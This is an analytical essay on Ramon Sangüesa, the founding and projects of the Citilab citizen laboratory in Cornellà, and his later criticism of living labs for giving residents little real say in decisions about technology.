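# Ramon Sangüesa on citizen participation in technology, from Citilab to data and AI

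## Sangüesa and the plan for a citizen laboratory, to 2007

Ramon Sangüesa is a Catalan researcher in artificial intelligence who has spent much of his career on the political question of how far people without technical training can help design digital systems and decide what those systems are for. In the 2000s he helped found Citilab, which opened in 2007 in Cornellà de Llobregat, a town next to Barcelona. Citilab is a citizen laboratory, a local institution where residents learn about technology by doing their own projects with staff support. Sangüesa directed its innovation work and, after leaving, criticised it for giving residents too little say in how it ran.

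According to *Ramon Sangüesa*, a 2015 biography from the CCCB, Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture, he holds a doctorate in artificial intelligence and machine learning and spent twenty years researching and teaching at the Technical University of Catalonia. He also has a master's degree in science communication. He directed the work on applications at i2CAT, a Catalan foundation for internet research, from its creation.

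i2CAT grew out of a proposal by Artur Serra, an anthropologist at the same university and the other main author of the Citilab idea. Between 1990 and 1993 Serra had studied the computer scientists of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh much as other anthropologists study a village. He came home wanting to build something. As Serra Hurtado (2015), in *Communities of Knowledge and Information*, tells it under his full name, analysing innovative groups was not enough for him, and he wanted to find out whether one could design new ones. He helped to start a research programme on the next generation of the internet in 1999, which became the i2CAT foundation in 2003. Citilab was to try the same thing with the population of a town.

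### What the founders had to build on

Spain already had telecentres, public centres that offer internet access and basic digital training. Barcelona also had community networks, in which residents shared connections and equipment and taught one another to use them. Serra began promoting internet access among neighbourhood groups in 1995, which led to two networks, Nou Barris Net and RavalNet. He then tried for years to join the city's networks into one but failed. He writes that this was partly because he could not convince Barcelona's council that it was only the city's government, not the city itself. In the same years, journalists, teachers, architects and industrial workers in Cornellà built their own networks. Citilab grew out of one of these, CornellaNet, which V. Badenes directed.

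Citilab also inherited ideas from the design professions. Designers had long watched people use products in order to improve them, but the people being watched made none of the decisions. Sangüesa (2013), in *La tecnocultura y su democratización*, credits the Tavistock Institute in England, and after it the Scandinavian tradition of participatory design, with giving users a more active part. In participatory design, the people who will use a system help to design it by proposing ideas and correcting the designers' own. In co-design, the term Citilab's staff came to prefer, citizens and professionals define a project together and then develop it. The two approaches differ mostly in who sets the task. For example, a hospital can invite nurses to help design a records system that it has already decided to buy, whereas in co-design the nurses would also help decide whether records were the problem.

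The term "living lab" usually means a partnership of public bodies, companies, researchers and users that develops and tests innovations in everyday settings. The European Network of Living Labs, which began in November 2006 under Finland's presidency of the European Union, defines living labs as user-centred ecosystems of open innovation that bring research into real communities, according to Diputació de Barcelona's *enoll xarxa europea de living labs* (2017). "Open innovation" is a term from business strategy for companies that look for ideas outside the company. But Serra (2013), in *Tres problemas sobre los laboratorios ciudadanos*, concedes that there was no general agreement on what a living lab is. Some people meant a technique for testing products on users before they go on sale, while others meant a permanent local institution. Serra distinguished labs that help companies learn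 what customers want from labs that try to open innovation to everybody. He kept the name "citizen laboratory" for the second kind, with Citilab as his example.

### From access to innovation

The argument for Citilab starts from the aims of the community networks. The first was access, because a person without a connection is shut out of whatever happens online. The second was digital literacy, because a connection does little for someone who doesn't know how to use it. The third was participation. Citilab's staff later wrote that the Cornellà networks had hoped the internet would create new public spaces and new dialogue between citizens (*Citilab-Cornellà*, 2012, an entry for the Guangzhou Award, an international prize for urban innovation).

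In the autumn of 2000 the leaders of CornellaNet and other Barcelona networks organised the first world congress of community networks, which drew more than 600 people. They wanted to learn from other countries how to get everyone online. In Serra Hurtado's account, they concluded from the congress that the goals of access and literacy would be met once everybody could send messages and browse, but new technology would still come from the same few universities and companies. He then asked whether a town could give all its residents the capacity to produce knowledge and innovation. Citilab's staff call this "innovation literacy".

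Serra relies heavily on a comparison with reading. Industrial economies needed workers who could read, so they built schools and taught everyone, and people no longer think of literacy as a talent. Serra also compares the Catalan innovation system with Catalonia's health service, which has a few highly specialised hospitals at the top, general hospitals in the middle and a primary care centre within reach of every neighbourhood. He describes the innovation system as having only the top level, a small number of good research centres, most of them in Barcelona, with little contact with the people who live around them. A citizen laboratory would be something like the primary care centre.

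Serra's fieldwork in Pittsburgh had persuaded him that computer scientists share values as well as skills, and that they prize designing new things above most else. He later found support in Pau Contreras's 2004 study of a community of hackers, who held much the same values although none of them earned a living from research. The study is some evidence that technologists' working culture can survive outside a university, but weak evidence that it can be passed on to the general public, because hackers choose to take part. Serra acknowledges this when he describes the problem as how to spread the pattern to the population at large, which Citilab tried to do as an experiment.

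Sangüesa reached the same practical conclusion from a different starting point. He uses "technoculture", a term from the Catalan sociologist Salvador Giner, for a culture shaped by computation and automated decisions. Banks' trading systems make decisions every millisecond, and other programs manage supply chains or simulate the climate for policymakers. In his view, residents who have learned to browse the web can talk about such systems but still can't change them. Drawing on the philosopher Douglas Kellner's point that digital technology is a means of production as well as communication, Sangüesa argues that people can't bring it under democratic control through debate alone and must also be able to make it.

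Sangüesa's model for how people who make things come to take part in decisions is open-source software, where volunteers write programs together and newcomers earn a say in a project by doing good work on it. He draws from this his idea of agency, the capacity to act and decide, and ties citizens' agency to the ability to design digital technology critically. He admits that this is a very hard condition, because people must become competent before they can decide.

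It is also an odd condition for a democrat to accept. People can vote on taxes without passing an economics exam, and someone refused a loan by an automated system has a claim to be heard whether or not they can program. Sangüesa replies that the number of competent people can be raised, and that raising it should be the whole purpose of a democratising institution. This reply holds up only if the teaching reaches people who would not have found it on their own, and if the skill they gain gives them a real say. He later concluded that at Citilab it did not give them one.

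The two founders agreed on the institution but differed somewhat on its purpose. Serra wanted to widen the innovation system, which he hoped would make society and the economy more creative, while Sangüesa wanted more people to have power over technology. A laboratory full of residents making things could achieve Serra's aim without achieving Sangüesa's. These accounts all date from after Citilab opened. In 2010 Serra published an article on what citizen laboratories could be, in 2012 both men wrote for the same issue of a Catalan ethnology journal, and Serra's comparison with the health service comes from a separate 2013 article. Their reasoning may well have been less tidy when they were trying to persuade a town council.

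### When the idea took shape

Accounts disagree about when the Citilab project began. Citilab's prize entry puts the start in 1997, as does *Citilab-Cornellà*, a short profile by LABoral Centro de Arte, which worked on the same themes. Sangüesa's 2013 bibliography lists a proposal by Serra, Sangüesa and Badenes, dated 1998, whose Catalan title translates as "Can Suris, a citizen laboratory: proposal for the creation of Citilab". Serra traces the idea to the congress of 2000 and dates both the concept and the submission to Cornellà's council to 2002. Although the prize entry gives 1997 as the start of the project, it also says the idea first emerged after the congress.

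The 1998 document is the hardest evidence to reconcile with Serra's chronology. Its title already includes the building, the type of institution and the name Citilab, and Sangüesa cites it as the source for the original design. The year in the bibliography could be wrong, but the two references to 1997 also support an early date. The simplest reading is that the three men drafted a plan in the late 1990s, the congress gave them a better argument for it, and the council received a formal proposal in 2002. This is an inference, as none of the founders describes the sequence this way.

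The plan for Citilab is older than the European living-lab movement. Its founders contacted the living labs in 2006, and the new network recognised Citilab in 2007. Serra says that along the way he found people who were arguing for what he already had in mind. In *So what do you want to do?*, however, Laia Sánchez, who headed Citilab's Social Media Lab, lists becoming a living lab among the project's three founding goals, along with promoting digital literacy and providing a model for a more social internet. She also calls Citilab a founding member of the network. Given the dates, "early member" is safer, and the living-lab goal must have been added to the plan late, at least under that name. Citilab grew out of neighbourhood networks and adopted the vocabulary of European innovation policy shortly before it opened.

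### The model on paper

In the original design, as Sangüesa describes it, residents would bring ideas to Citilab, which would have some regular way of receiving them. When an idea became a project, other local people and organisations would join, some to share what they knew, some to learn and many to do both. Staff would work alongside the group, help it learn and keep track of what it found out, but they would not run the project or teach a syllabus.

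A local firm may then turn a project's results into a product, or the residents may start their own company. Other projects may also use what was learned, including methods such as a good way of running a group. Projects split and merge over time. Sangüesa compares this process to the "bootstrapping" of Douglas Engelbart, the American computing pioneer who wanted his researchers to use each tool they built to build the next one.

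Sangüesa recognised that such a laboratory is difficult to manage. Someone has to notice when two projects would be better combined, and move money partway through the year. The model also called for sharing decisions with the residents involved, which is slower and may lead to different decisions. Sangüesa mentions that these two styles of management conflict but does not offer a solution.

He is clearer about how a citizen laboratory can stop being one. It becomes a telecentre if it only trains beginners, a laboratory for experts if it hands the projects to people who already have the skills, and a business incubator if companies merely use its rooms and equipment. He also lists the living lab, which he sees as having limited power to democratise anything. Citilab's description of itself is hard to square with this list. Its current *Member profile* at the European Network of Living Labs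 describes a mixture of training centre, research centre and incubator for business and social initiatives. The original model needed all of those functions, but it was a citizen laboratory because residents' projects were supposed to connect them.

### The foundation and the opening

The legal vehicle was the Foundation for the Promotion of the Knowledge Society, a non-profit body with public and private patrons. Guangzhou Award lists the initial patrons. The government members were Cornellà's city council, the Catalan government and a "Council of Barcelona", probably the provincial council. The Catalan Foundation for Research was also a patron, as was a university that the English text calls the "University of Catalonia", presumably Sangüesa's own. The only company was the firm behind Cornellà's World Trade Center business park. The remaining patrons were two private individuals, Lluís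 Bayó Ortonoves and Antonio Morales Albarracín.

Although the project's model called for shared decisions, the foundation had a conventional structure, and those two names are the only sign of citizens in it. The entry mentions about 350 associations in Cornellà, but none of them is among the patrons, and it describes no procedure for residents to choose anyone.

The founders planned to fund the laboratory through public contributions, competitive research grants, consultancy, course fees, rents from entrepreneurs and returns on stakes in start-ups. They expected to reach a stable mix in about five years and accepted that several of these sources would bring in nothing at first. A grant from the European Regional Development Fund, which finances projects in the EU's regions, paid for converting Can Suris, an old textile factory, into the laboratory. It opened on 23 November 2007, according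 to *15th anniversary of Citilab* (2022), a notice from Punt TIC, the Catalan government's network of digital centres.

*P2P-oriented city initiatives and Barcelona's Citilab* (P2P Foundation, 2008), written by an early visitor, praised the team for addressing a broad population rather than the avant-garde artists or experienced computer users that similar places served. The visitor was the team's guest, and he described Citilab's intended public more than the people who actually came.

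The founders had reasoned that access and training were no longer enough, but by Sánchez's account their first visitors came for training. In the first months, staff asked everyone who came in, "So what do you want to do?" The question took people aback, as they had expected a list of courses. Many said that they wanted to learn so as not to be left behind, but could not say what.

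## How citizens' projects worked at Citilab, 2007 to 2010

At first, Citilab's staff gave newcomers roughly what they had expected, a course format called "0123". People learned to use the technology but did not go beyond that. This could have been a success for a telecentre, but Citilab's founders had wanted residents to make things, so the courses gave way to an approach in which the project came before the training. The clearest example is SenseTinta (Catalan for "without ink"), an online magazine made by residents with no training in computing.

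### SenseTinta

The SenseTinta group started without technology. In the first sessions, its members talked about what interested them and what they were good at. This avoided the difficulty newcomers had answering "So what do you want to do?" Someone who has no idea what to do with a computer may still know a lot about the town or be good at getting people to talk.

The group then took on a shared project, the magazine, and members learned new skills as the magazine needed them. Someone with an article to illustrate has a reason to learn photo editing and can use the skill straight away. Members also taught one another, so the staff were no longer the only teachers. Six months later the group was holding most of its meetings online.

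The members started by talking in a room and ended up using the internet to run their own affairs. That last detail is the most persuasive part of the story because it shows more than a course exercise would. It is weaker evidence that they had become independent, because a group can meet online and still depend heavily on staff.

SenseTinta fits the idea of co-design fairly well, since the work grew out of the members' interests rather than a syllabus. It fits Sangüesa's idea of agency less well, because the members decided what to publish but used tools that other people had designed. Sánchez makes the same distinction in her own account of Citilab. She thinks it very important that citizens produce content with digital tools, as the members did with their magazine, and even more important that they can create or modify the tools.

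It is also hard to know how much of the improvement over "0123" came from the method. People who sit through several sessions about their interests before using a computer may be more committed than people who sign up for a course, and the staff had more experience by then. Citilab's own people wrote the accounts of these projects and reported no comparison group. One working magazine shows that residents without training could make one, but not how many others would have or how many would have dropped out.

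### Seniorlab

Several of Citilab's projects were not Sangüesa's, and not all of them test his ideas. Seniorlab, a project for people over 50, is the best documented of these. C. Bezos was the first author of its 2008 project reports, and its team drew on Citilab, i2CAT and the Autonomous University of Barcelona.

The Seniorlab team developed something close to the SenseTinta method by trial and error. In *Age Is Not a Barrier* (2009), a conference abstract, the team says that finding a suitable way to teach was not easy, and that it eventually learned from the participants how they best took up new technology. One way was to relate the technology to their own lives. Much of the work dealt with the group's heritage and memories, so the members had to learn how to conduct interviews, search for records and document facts, as well as how to use computers.

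In a 2011 post, *Promoting the new digital culture to elder people*, the European exchange programme for cities URBACT reported that members had to spend only two afternoons at Citilab, plus as much time as they liked at home. The invitation asked them whether their computers, appliances, clothes and cars suited them, and what they would improve in care, travel or personal finances. These are questions one would ask a designer or a designer's client, and they imply that an older person who struggles with a device may have found a fault in it.

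Citilab's 2012 entry for the Guangzhou Award lists the results of this work. Seniorlab's members turned life stories into a digital record of local heritage. They worked on Connect Alzheimer, an online service to support the families of people with the disease. They also studied Loppukiri, a residence in Helsinki that its older owners had designed and organised themselves. Of these examples, Loppukiri has the most to do with control, although it has the least to do with computers. The members discussed the model but did not build a residence of their own.

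The entry quotes an older woman at a Citilab session: "Nobody offered to me such opportunity to innovate before." It then says Seniorlab has proved that older people can innovate. That is reasonable if it means that some can, given time and support. The team was too small to show much about older people in Cornellà generally, with 13 members in 2008 and 25 in 2009. URBACT describes it as a mixture of over-50s, professionals and researchers, so it may have included even fewer older residents than those figures suggest.

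Seniorlab won outside recognition in 2010, when Imserso, Spain's institute for older people and social services, gave Citilab a prize for quality and good practice. The jury singled out the co-design of technology with older people. Its reasons, as URBACT quotes them, concern the approach and don't include any measure of what the participants had learned or whether anyone used what they made.

### Clubs, teachers and computing without computers

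SporTIC centred on a football club's broadcasts. A club's members already know one another and share an interest, so they need less of the preliminary talk that SenseTinta depended on, and they have a reason to continue after the staff move on. But a method that works with a club may not work with strangers. Like the magazine, SporTIC produced content, and Sánchez's point about tools applies equally to both.

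Edutech went further into the technology. It worked with teachers and used Scratch, a programming language from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which beginners build programs by fitting blocks together on a screen. Each teacher had to build a Scratch program that taught a lesson in their own subject, so the content was already familiar. A history teacher programming a quiz, for instance, would still have to decide exactly what should happen after a wrong answer, which is a small piece of software design.

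Edutech therefore comes closer than SenseTinta to what Sangüesa meant by agency, and a teacher can pass the skill on to a class. But teachers are educated professionals used to learning new material, so their success would be weaker evidence for the claim that mattered most to Citilab, that it could reach people who would never have taken up programming on their own. Citilab also backed S4A, which Sánchez describes as a combination of Scratch with Arduino, a small circuit board that lets a program interact with physical objects.

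Tecnolab taught computing without computers. For example, people can learn how a sorting procedure works by following fixed rules to line up in order of height. This approach is relevant to automated decisions because people can understand the rule behind a decision without being able to operate the machine that applies it. However, this kind of learning produces no magazine or broadcast, so it is harder for an outsider to check.

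### UrbanLabs

UrbanLabs, a series of meetings on digital services for cities, involved rather different people. Enric Senabre Hidalgo coordinated it, and Platoniq, a group of cultural producers and software developers, helped with its working methods. LABoral's *UrbanLabs* (2008) describes it as a "project of projects" for citizens, entrepreneurs and creative people who were already working on transport, city planning or group decisions, for example. It borrowed its philosophy from free software and had the grand aim of an "operating system for the city", meaning some way to see all these initiatives together.

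The clearest account of what people did there is of a workshop on 24 October 2009, the last day of that year's meeting. Lift lab ran the workshop, which began with a presentation and discussion of Barcelona's problems and the data available about them. Small groups then worked out how existing data and infrastructure could support new services. The exercises covered social and organisational questions as well as technical ones (*Lift @ Citilab*, 2009, the organisers' own report). The topics included transport, tourism, gentrification and ecology.

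Lift lab had announced 25 participants, and *Lift @ Citilab in Barcelona* (2009) counts 30, including designers and engineers. The one-day workshop aimed to produce sketches of the near future. Its participants already had skills that SenseTinta's members were only starting to acquire, and it dealt more with Barcelona's data than with anything Cornellà's residents had brought in. The workshop shows that "participants" in Citilab's activities could be very different people, though one event doesn't make Citilab the laboratory for experts that Sangüesa warned against.

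### The method as Citilab wrote it down

José Antonio Galaso, who was in charge of projects at Citilab, later described the general procedure in *Metodología de innovación con ciudadanos por el CitiLab de Cornellà* (2013). A laboratory first spends one to two years attracting people through activities and studying what motivates them, preferably with help from sociologists and anthropologists. Over roughly another year, which overlaps with the first period, it develops its methods and trains people in them under staff supervision. Public bodies and companies bring in their own problems only after that. Galaso says the whole process takes two to four years.

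Within that framework, residents first form a learning group. The staff introduce them to digital technology, encourage them to question things, and get them working in teams on projects. Some of these groups develop into what Galaso calls a community of practice for innovation, whose members share a craft and produce prototypes. As in SenseTinta, the laboratory adds skills when the members see that their project needs them. But Galaso gives technology a more prominent role at the start, to shake people out of their habits, whereas SenseTinta left it out of the first sessions.

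The larger difference is that Galaso has public bodies and companies supply the needs that citizens work on, and he describes those bodies as clients of the laboratory. He still calls the citizen the "undisputed king" of project work, and sees no conflict because the people who will use a new service are the ones helping to invent it. He also wants everyone's reward to be clear, whether or not it is money. Taking problems from clients is a sensible way to keep a laboratory solvent, but it is a step back from co-design as Citilab's staff had defined it, because someone else has already chosen the problem by the time residents join.

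In Galaso's first example, a group of Spanish living labs wanted a shared online platform for their knowledge and joint projects, which became RECECO, the Network of Knowledge Centres. Citilab brought the centres together to define what they needed, then hired a company to build it. When the company's first attempts did not meet the requirements, Citilab turned to the people who had gathered there around Scratch and asked whether the platform could use Smalltalk, the language Scratch was built on.

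The two groups then worked together. The centres took the lead in deciding what the platform should do, and the programmers suggested improvements and ways to build it. Citilab made rough prototypes so that the centres could understand and approve a proposal before anyone wrote the final version. The participants then built and revised the platform piece by piece. Galaso presents the platform as one product that met the needs of three groups, and it is a good example of a community at Citilab succeeding where a contractor had failed. But institutions made the request, and the citizens who played an important part in the project were those who could program.

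His other example is Legazpi, a Basque town of about 7,000 people by his count, whose council asked Citilab to help it plan a living lab. The team kept the method it had used in Cornellà, where individual residents had turned up, but in Legazpi it worked mainly through local associations. Galaso adds that digital technology could not play the same disruptive role there. Since both the participants and the role of technology could change, Citilab seems to have been exporting mostly a way of running groups.

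Whether Citilab's model could be used elsewhere was already a public question in 2009. CCCB's *I+C+i. Citilab model?* (2009) announced a free debate with Sangüesa on how Citilab worked and whether its model was viable for promoting culture. Citilab had then been open for about two years, so by Galaso's timetable it might still have been setting itself up.

### Who the members were

A visitor from the P2P Foundation in October 2008 found Citilab full every afternoon with children, teenagers and older people. By 2010 it had about 4,500 members, who paid 3 euros a year. The fee was low enough to keep almost nobody out, and it would have raised only about 13,500 euros a year. Only about 24% of members had tertiary education.

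About 85% of the members, or some 3,825 people, lived in Cornellà or neighbouring towns. Even if all of them had lived in Cornellà, they would have made up about 4.4% of its 86,519 inhabitants, and the true share must have been lower. This is respectable for a voluntary centre less than three years old, but far from the universal literacy that Serra took as his comparison. Membership also involves much less commitment than working on a project. Seniorlab's 25 people in 2009 would be roughly half a percent of the 2010 membership.

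Citilab's award entry gives higher figures for 2012: 5,800 members and users, and 50,000 visitors, participants or users over five years. These categories are too broad to compare with the 2010 count. According to the entry, Citilab judged its work by the number of people and organisations involved, the number of projects, the number of projects passed to associations or companies, and how often publications and the media mentioned it. The third measure tracks projects beyond Citilab, but none of the four records whether a resident could do something new a year later or had changed a decision.

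In February 2010 the sociologist Jordi Colobrans surveyed Citilab's members and found that most identified it with its building and with access to technology. Few identified it with its labs, which were supposed to distinguish it from a telecentre. How reliable this result is depends on how many members he reached and how he worded the question. People asked what a place is often name the building, and someone who came to use a computer could still have joined a project later.

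Colobrans was involved in Citilab's work himself. In *Pasos para una Sociología de la Innovación* (2011), he describes his part in LaborLab, a project to help people create new kinds of work, with money from the Catalan employment service. He also describes an ethnography group started at Citilab in the 2010–11 academic year. Each member enrolled in a course as an ordinary student, took notes on what they and their classmates learned, and wrote up the experience with advice on how to improve the teaching.

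Three years after it opened, Citilab still offered courses in computing and electronics, and the group of researchers who wanted to observe how it spread digital literacy signed up for those. Their choice fits the survey. The simplest explanation for the members' answers is that most knew Citilab through its rooms, computers and classes, and that only a small minority took part in projects like SenseTinta. In 2013 Sangüesa took a more critical view of the projects themselves, but the survey had already pointed to a problem that better projects alone could not solve, since most members did not seem to think of Citilab as a place to do projects.

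## Sangüesa's criticism of living labs and of Citilab, 2010 to 2016

The title of a text Sangüesa posted in 2010, which translates as "Change of course: life after Citilab", suggests that he had left Citilab by then. His fullest criticism came in the article on technoculture, published in Catalan in 2012 and in Spanish in 2013. Most of the article compares different kinds of laboratory, and only one paragraph covers Citilab's management. But Sangüesa judges all the labs, including Citilab, by how far each enables citizens to design technology critically and lets them decide.

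### From social shaping to a share in decisions

Sangüesa cites critics from Herbert Marcuse and Jürgen Habermas to the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, who hold that social interests shape technology. People could therefore have shaped it differently, and they can try to bring it under democratic control. He rejects the view that technology follows its own laws, which would leave citizens nothing to decide. He sees a sign of that view in the title of Kevin Kelly's 2010 book, *What Technology Wants*.

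That last step is the weak one, because social forces also shape languages and house prices, and no assembly controls either. Sangüesa turns to labs because he needs institutions through which citizens could shape technology. He thinks this need is growing because anything digital can be programmed, and programs now run machines that make objects and even living tissue.

He borrows two scales to compare labs. Feenberg distinguishes strategic participants, who shape how a technology develops, from subjugated participants, who only consume it. Sangüesa illustrates the second kind with the opening of the film *Kitchen Stories*, in which a woman vacuums a room wearing a mask that measures the energy she uses, while observers at a table watch her. She supplies data for better household appliances but decides nothing about them.

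The other scale is Sherry Arnstein's ladder of 1969, which ranks participation by how much power participants have. Its eight rungs rise from manipulation, through informing and consultation, to citizen control. Sangüesa puts education on the bottom rung beside manipulation, which is surprising because he helped to found a place of learning. Arnstein's reason was that officials often "educated" residents into accepting plans they had already made. On this scale, teaching ranks low unless it leads to decisions.

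Sangüesa concludes that democratising technology requires more citizens who can design critically and a real share in decisions for those who learn, and a lab can fail to provide either. He links the two through open-source communities, his model for how people earn a say through good work.

### Living labs, hacklabs and the World Wide Lab

The early history of living labs resembles the film. Hernández, Vilariño and Domènech, in *Laboratorios ciudadanos*, describe the PlaceLab, a flat that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in July 2004 and that researchers consider the first living lab. Volunteers lived there for ten days at a time among sensors and cameras. The PlaceLab's researchers had moved their experiment into an ordinary building, but they still chose what to measure and what the volunteers could contribute.

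Sangüesa places living labs low on Arnstein's ladder and doubts that they teach people to design. He relies on a 2010 study by Dutilleul, Birrer and Mensink, who found that the term "living lab" was used for three things: a real-life setting for observing users, a way of involving users in product development, and a type of innovation system. By his account, they found no body representing citizens in the management of the European network. In most living labs, users were closer to subjugated participants than to strategic ones. In its official texts, the European Union presented the labs as instruments of participation, while others involved in them mostly praised the lower risks and costs for companies.

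He also complains that people who contribute ideas to a living lab often have no clear way of getting credit for them or a share in whatever comes of them. In his view, citizens may offer ideas and feedback, but other people lead the design and make the decisions.

Sangüesa's verdict is stronger than this evidence supports. He did not survey living labs himself, and the other study he cites as confirming the finding is by Mensink and Birrer, two of the three researchers who wrote the first. The European network had about 250 active labs, and some may have treated citizens much better than others. But the labs' defenders had little evidence to counter his criticism. In the next article of the same journal issue, Serra accepts that living labs need more rigorous evaluation and says it is unclear whether they had produced innovations comparable in number or quality to those of older institutions.

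Hacklabs do better in Sangüesa's comparison. These are workshops, usually run by their members, where people who share an interest in technology meet to build things. Most have open procedures, so a newcomer can learn to design and also influence how the place works. But he worries that many have lost their political purpose. When he visited TechShop, a commercial workshop in Mountain View, California, its founder showed him two telephones with direct lines to the US Patent Office and the Department of Commerce, which members could use to start patenting what they had made. Sangüesa thinks members of the 1980s hacklabs would have considered this contrary to their aims.

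The "World Wide Lab" is the sociologist Bruno Latour's name for research that has spread beyond the laboratory building. Sangüesa's example is Foldit, an online game in which thousands of players work out how proteins fold. Players have found new folding strategies and contributed to published results, so they go well beyond education and help to create scientific knowledge. Professional scientists still seem to choose the questions, although Latour describes a French initiative in which citizens set the research agenda. This is a problem for Sangüesa's model, which assumed that competence would give people a say, because Foldit's players are competent but have little say in the research.

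### Citilab's closed decisions

Sangüesa found the same gap at Citilab. He credits some of its projects with raising people's skills. In one, children learned both storytelling and programming by writing scripts for cartoons in Scratch. UrbanLabs tried to apply such skills to decisions about the city. He is less enthusiastic about SenseTinta and about SporTIC, in which teenage footballers learned to film, direct and stream their own matches. Both taught some production skills, but he thinks they were mostly about content. That puts them closer to Feenberg's emphasis on joining public debate than to the design of digital technology.

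Whatever residents learned at Citilab, they had no voice or vote on where its projects and resources went. Managers decided in private which projects to support. They followed a conventional annual plan and largely reacted to Spanish and European calls for funding. Sangüesa accepts that this brought in money but warns that it could lead the lab away from what the surrounding community needed. For instance, a grant for research on home sensors would pay for such a project even if nobody in Cornellà had asked for it.

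Sangüesa directed Citilab's innovation work, so he was in a good position to know. He also shares some responsibility for what he describes, though he says in the article only in general terms that he had designed some of these institutions and studied others. He cites no minutes, budgets or interviews. The foundation's first list of patrons supports him, since it included none of the town's associations. His account is credible, but it comes from one former insider and doesn't include the managers' side.

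His counterexample is Medialab Prado, a cultural centre belonging to Madrid's city council. It kept its own lines of interest but opened calls for projects and collaborators, shared leadership within each line, and had an explicit policy on the commons, meaning knowledge that a community produces and governs together. Psegiannaki and García-Triviño (2025), in *Medialab Prado como laboratorio ciudadano en el contexto tecnocultural, urbano y arquitectónico*, explain how the calls worked in its Interactivos? programme. A first call invited people to propose projects. A second invited anyone interested to join the teams behind the selected proposals, which they could do by turning up on the first day.

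Medialab Prado's only evaluation, from October 2019 to March 2020, found that nearly all the active participants had worked with people they would not otherwise have worked with. Women aged 44 or under made up more than 70% of participants in three of the four workshops studied, which is unusual for a technology workshop but not representative of Madrid's population. The open calls improved on Citilab's procedure as Sangüesa describes it. However, inviting residents to propose projects does not let them choose between proposals or set the budget, and the top rung of Arnstein's ladder requires that kind of control.

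Sangüesa pictures the four things a citizen laboratory can turn into, from telecentre to business incubator, as the corners of a square. Outside conditions can push the laboratory towards any of them. It moves towards the telecentre when staff adopt what he calls the "deficit model" and treat residents mainly as people who lack knowledge. The 2010 survey, in which most members associated Citilab with its building and with access to technology, suggests that Citilab was closest to the telecentre. A grant for work with companies could instead push a laboratory towards the living lab or the incubator.

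### Who has time to become competent

Sangüesa warns that hacklabs, though open, may reproduce a division between people who know and people who don't, and that insiders can misuse the procedures meant to reward merit. His own standard also risks elitism. If people earn the right to decide by showing competence, those with free evenings and some earlier training will earn it first. A parent working shifts may never earn it, despite having more at stake in an automated benefits system than any of them.

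Sangüesa wants to widen the training beyond web design, programming and robotics, so that citizens learn to understand and design whole sociotechnical systems, meaning the software together with the people and organisations around it. People could then contribute more kinds of knowledge. A care worker, for example, knows things about a scheduling system that its programmer doesn't, and could help redesign it before writing any code. But a whole system is much harder to understand than a Scratch exercise, and Sangüesa doesn't say how people short of time would manage it.

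Later work on citizen laboratories puts more weight on the help people get. Gómez Abad (2025), in *Innovar desde los cuidados*, used observation and interviews to study LABNL, a public laboratory in Monterrey, Mexico, that took Medialab Prado as one of its models. He concludes that mediators, the staff who keep groups working together and deal with conflicts, were essential to people's participation. He also stresses the knowledge people gain from living with a problem, without needing a course. Gómez Abad belongs to LABNL, so one would expect him to value its staff's work, but his point fits what happened with SenseTinta, where the staff began with members' interests.

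The Library Living Lab in Sant Cugat del Vallès, near Barcelona, more directly challenges the idea that competence must come first. In 2011 a neighbourhood association began to set out what it wanted from a public library then under construction, and chose technological innovation as the focus. A university-linked research centre took up the idea and proposed a living lab inside the library. The lab began work in 2015. The residents had therefore influenced the institution's purpose before it had taught them anything. Hernández and colleagues, who include a researcher from that centre, argue more generally that inviting people to participate, or giving them a room full of 3D printers, does not change who has power. They think the community must also be able to use the place in ways its organisers had not planned.

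Sangüesa's criticism of Citilab doesn't need the competence condition, because residents can vote on a laboratory's priorities without being able to program. The condition also gives managers an excuse, since they could always reply that the members were not ready yet. His criticism is stronger if it rests on Arnstein's ladder alone and treats training as a way to better inform people's decisions.

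### Serra's case for labs everywhere

Serra looked at the same institutions and mostly wanted more of them. He asks whether citizen laboratories could grow into a universal innovation system and whether taking part in producing knowledge might become a right. In Catalonia, he had been working since 2006 on Catlab, a plan to add citizens' organisations to an innovation system made up of government, research centres and companies. He also describes Barcelona Laboratori, a project to bring a second generation of laboratories into schools, cultural centres and pensioners' clubs. He admits that such efforts had not yet changed Catalan science policy.

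One of Sangüesa's examples, Guifi.net, meets his standard better than Citilab does. It began in rural Catalonia, where activists built their own wireless network. By 2013 it connected more than 20,000 nodes that residents, companies, organisations and town councils had set up on their own initiative. Its users were making the infrastructure themselves, so they come about as close to Feenberg's strategic participants as those in any Catalan case in either article.

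Serra also writes that living labs can reduce social resistance to risky fields such as biotechnology and nanotechnology by involving the population from the start. This is close to the bottom rung of Arnstein's ladder, because it treats people's objections as an obstacle to overcome. Spreading laboratories to every neighbourhood would let more people learn and make things, but it would not give them a say in decisions. If every new laboratory copied Citilab's management, the expansion would also spread the problem Sangüesa had described.

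### Prototypes without a community

In the summer of 2016 Sangüesa returned to the subject in a short, funny essay for CCCB's website. It opens with a breathless list of organisations and projects with "lab" in their names. He also makes fun of himself, recalling that Citilab's staff called their participants "labbers" and were "very Californian back then". By "Californian" he means the style of the design consultancy IDEO, which labs copied so eagerly that some people took "lab" to mean "Post-it".

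According to Sangüesa, labs felt obliged to generate a community around each project. He jokes that eight out of ten prototypes he saw in those years were made of wire netting and plasticine, with the netting showing how the community would grow. Often the community didn't grow. Some projects didn't know how to attract or respect interested people, and others couldn't invest enough in them. Labs also sometimes lacked the staff to introduce a prototype to the people it was for, bring them into the institution and get it made.

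In his article, people took part and learned but management kept the decisions, whereas in the essay many projects never gained the people who could have shared in decisions. Both explanations may well be true of the same laboratory, since people have less reason to stay with a project whose future they can't influence. The essay gives no named cases, so it can't show how often either happened.

Sangüesa still thought labs had potential, and wanted to explore new practices and ways to pay for them. He liked the Madrid researcher Antonio Lafuente's suggestion to take the kitchen as a model instead. Home cooks innovate constantly, without an institution organising them and mostly without becoming famous. Sangüesa expected the word "kitchen" to catch on and go the same way as "lab", and noted that Google X already had a design "kitchen".

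Ricardo Amasté, who works with the Basque group ColaBoraBora, replied beneath the essay on 26 July 2016. He compared what was happening to the word "lab" with gentrification, in which a neighbourhood becomes fashionable and its residents move out. He wanted those who had long believed in labs to stay put, like old people who refuse to leave their homes. He said they should question how labs work, take them into the streets, and take advantage of the public finally understanding the word. He thought looking for another term would only create a new comfort zone. His example was a project that treated a public square as a living lab for community development.

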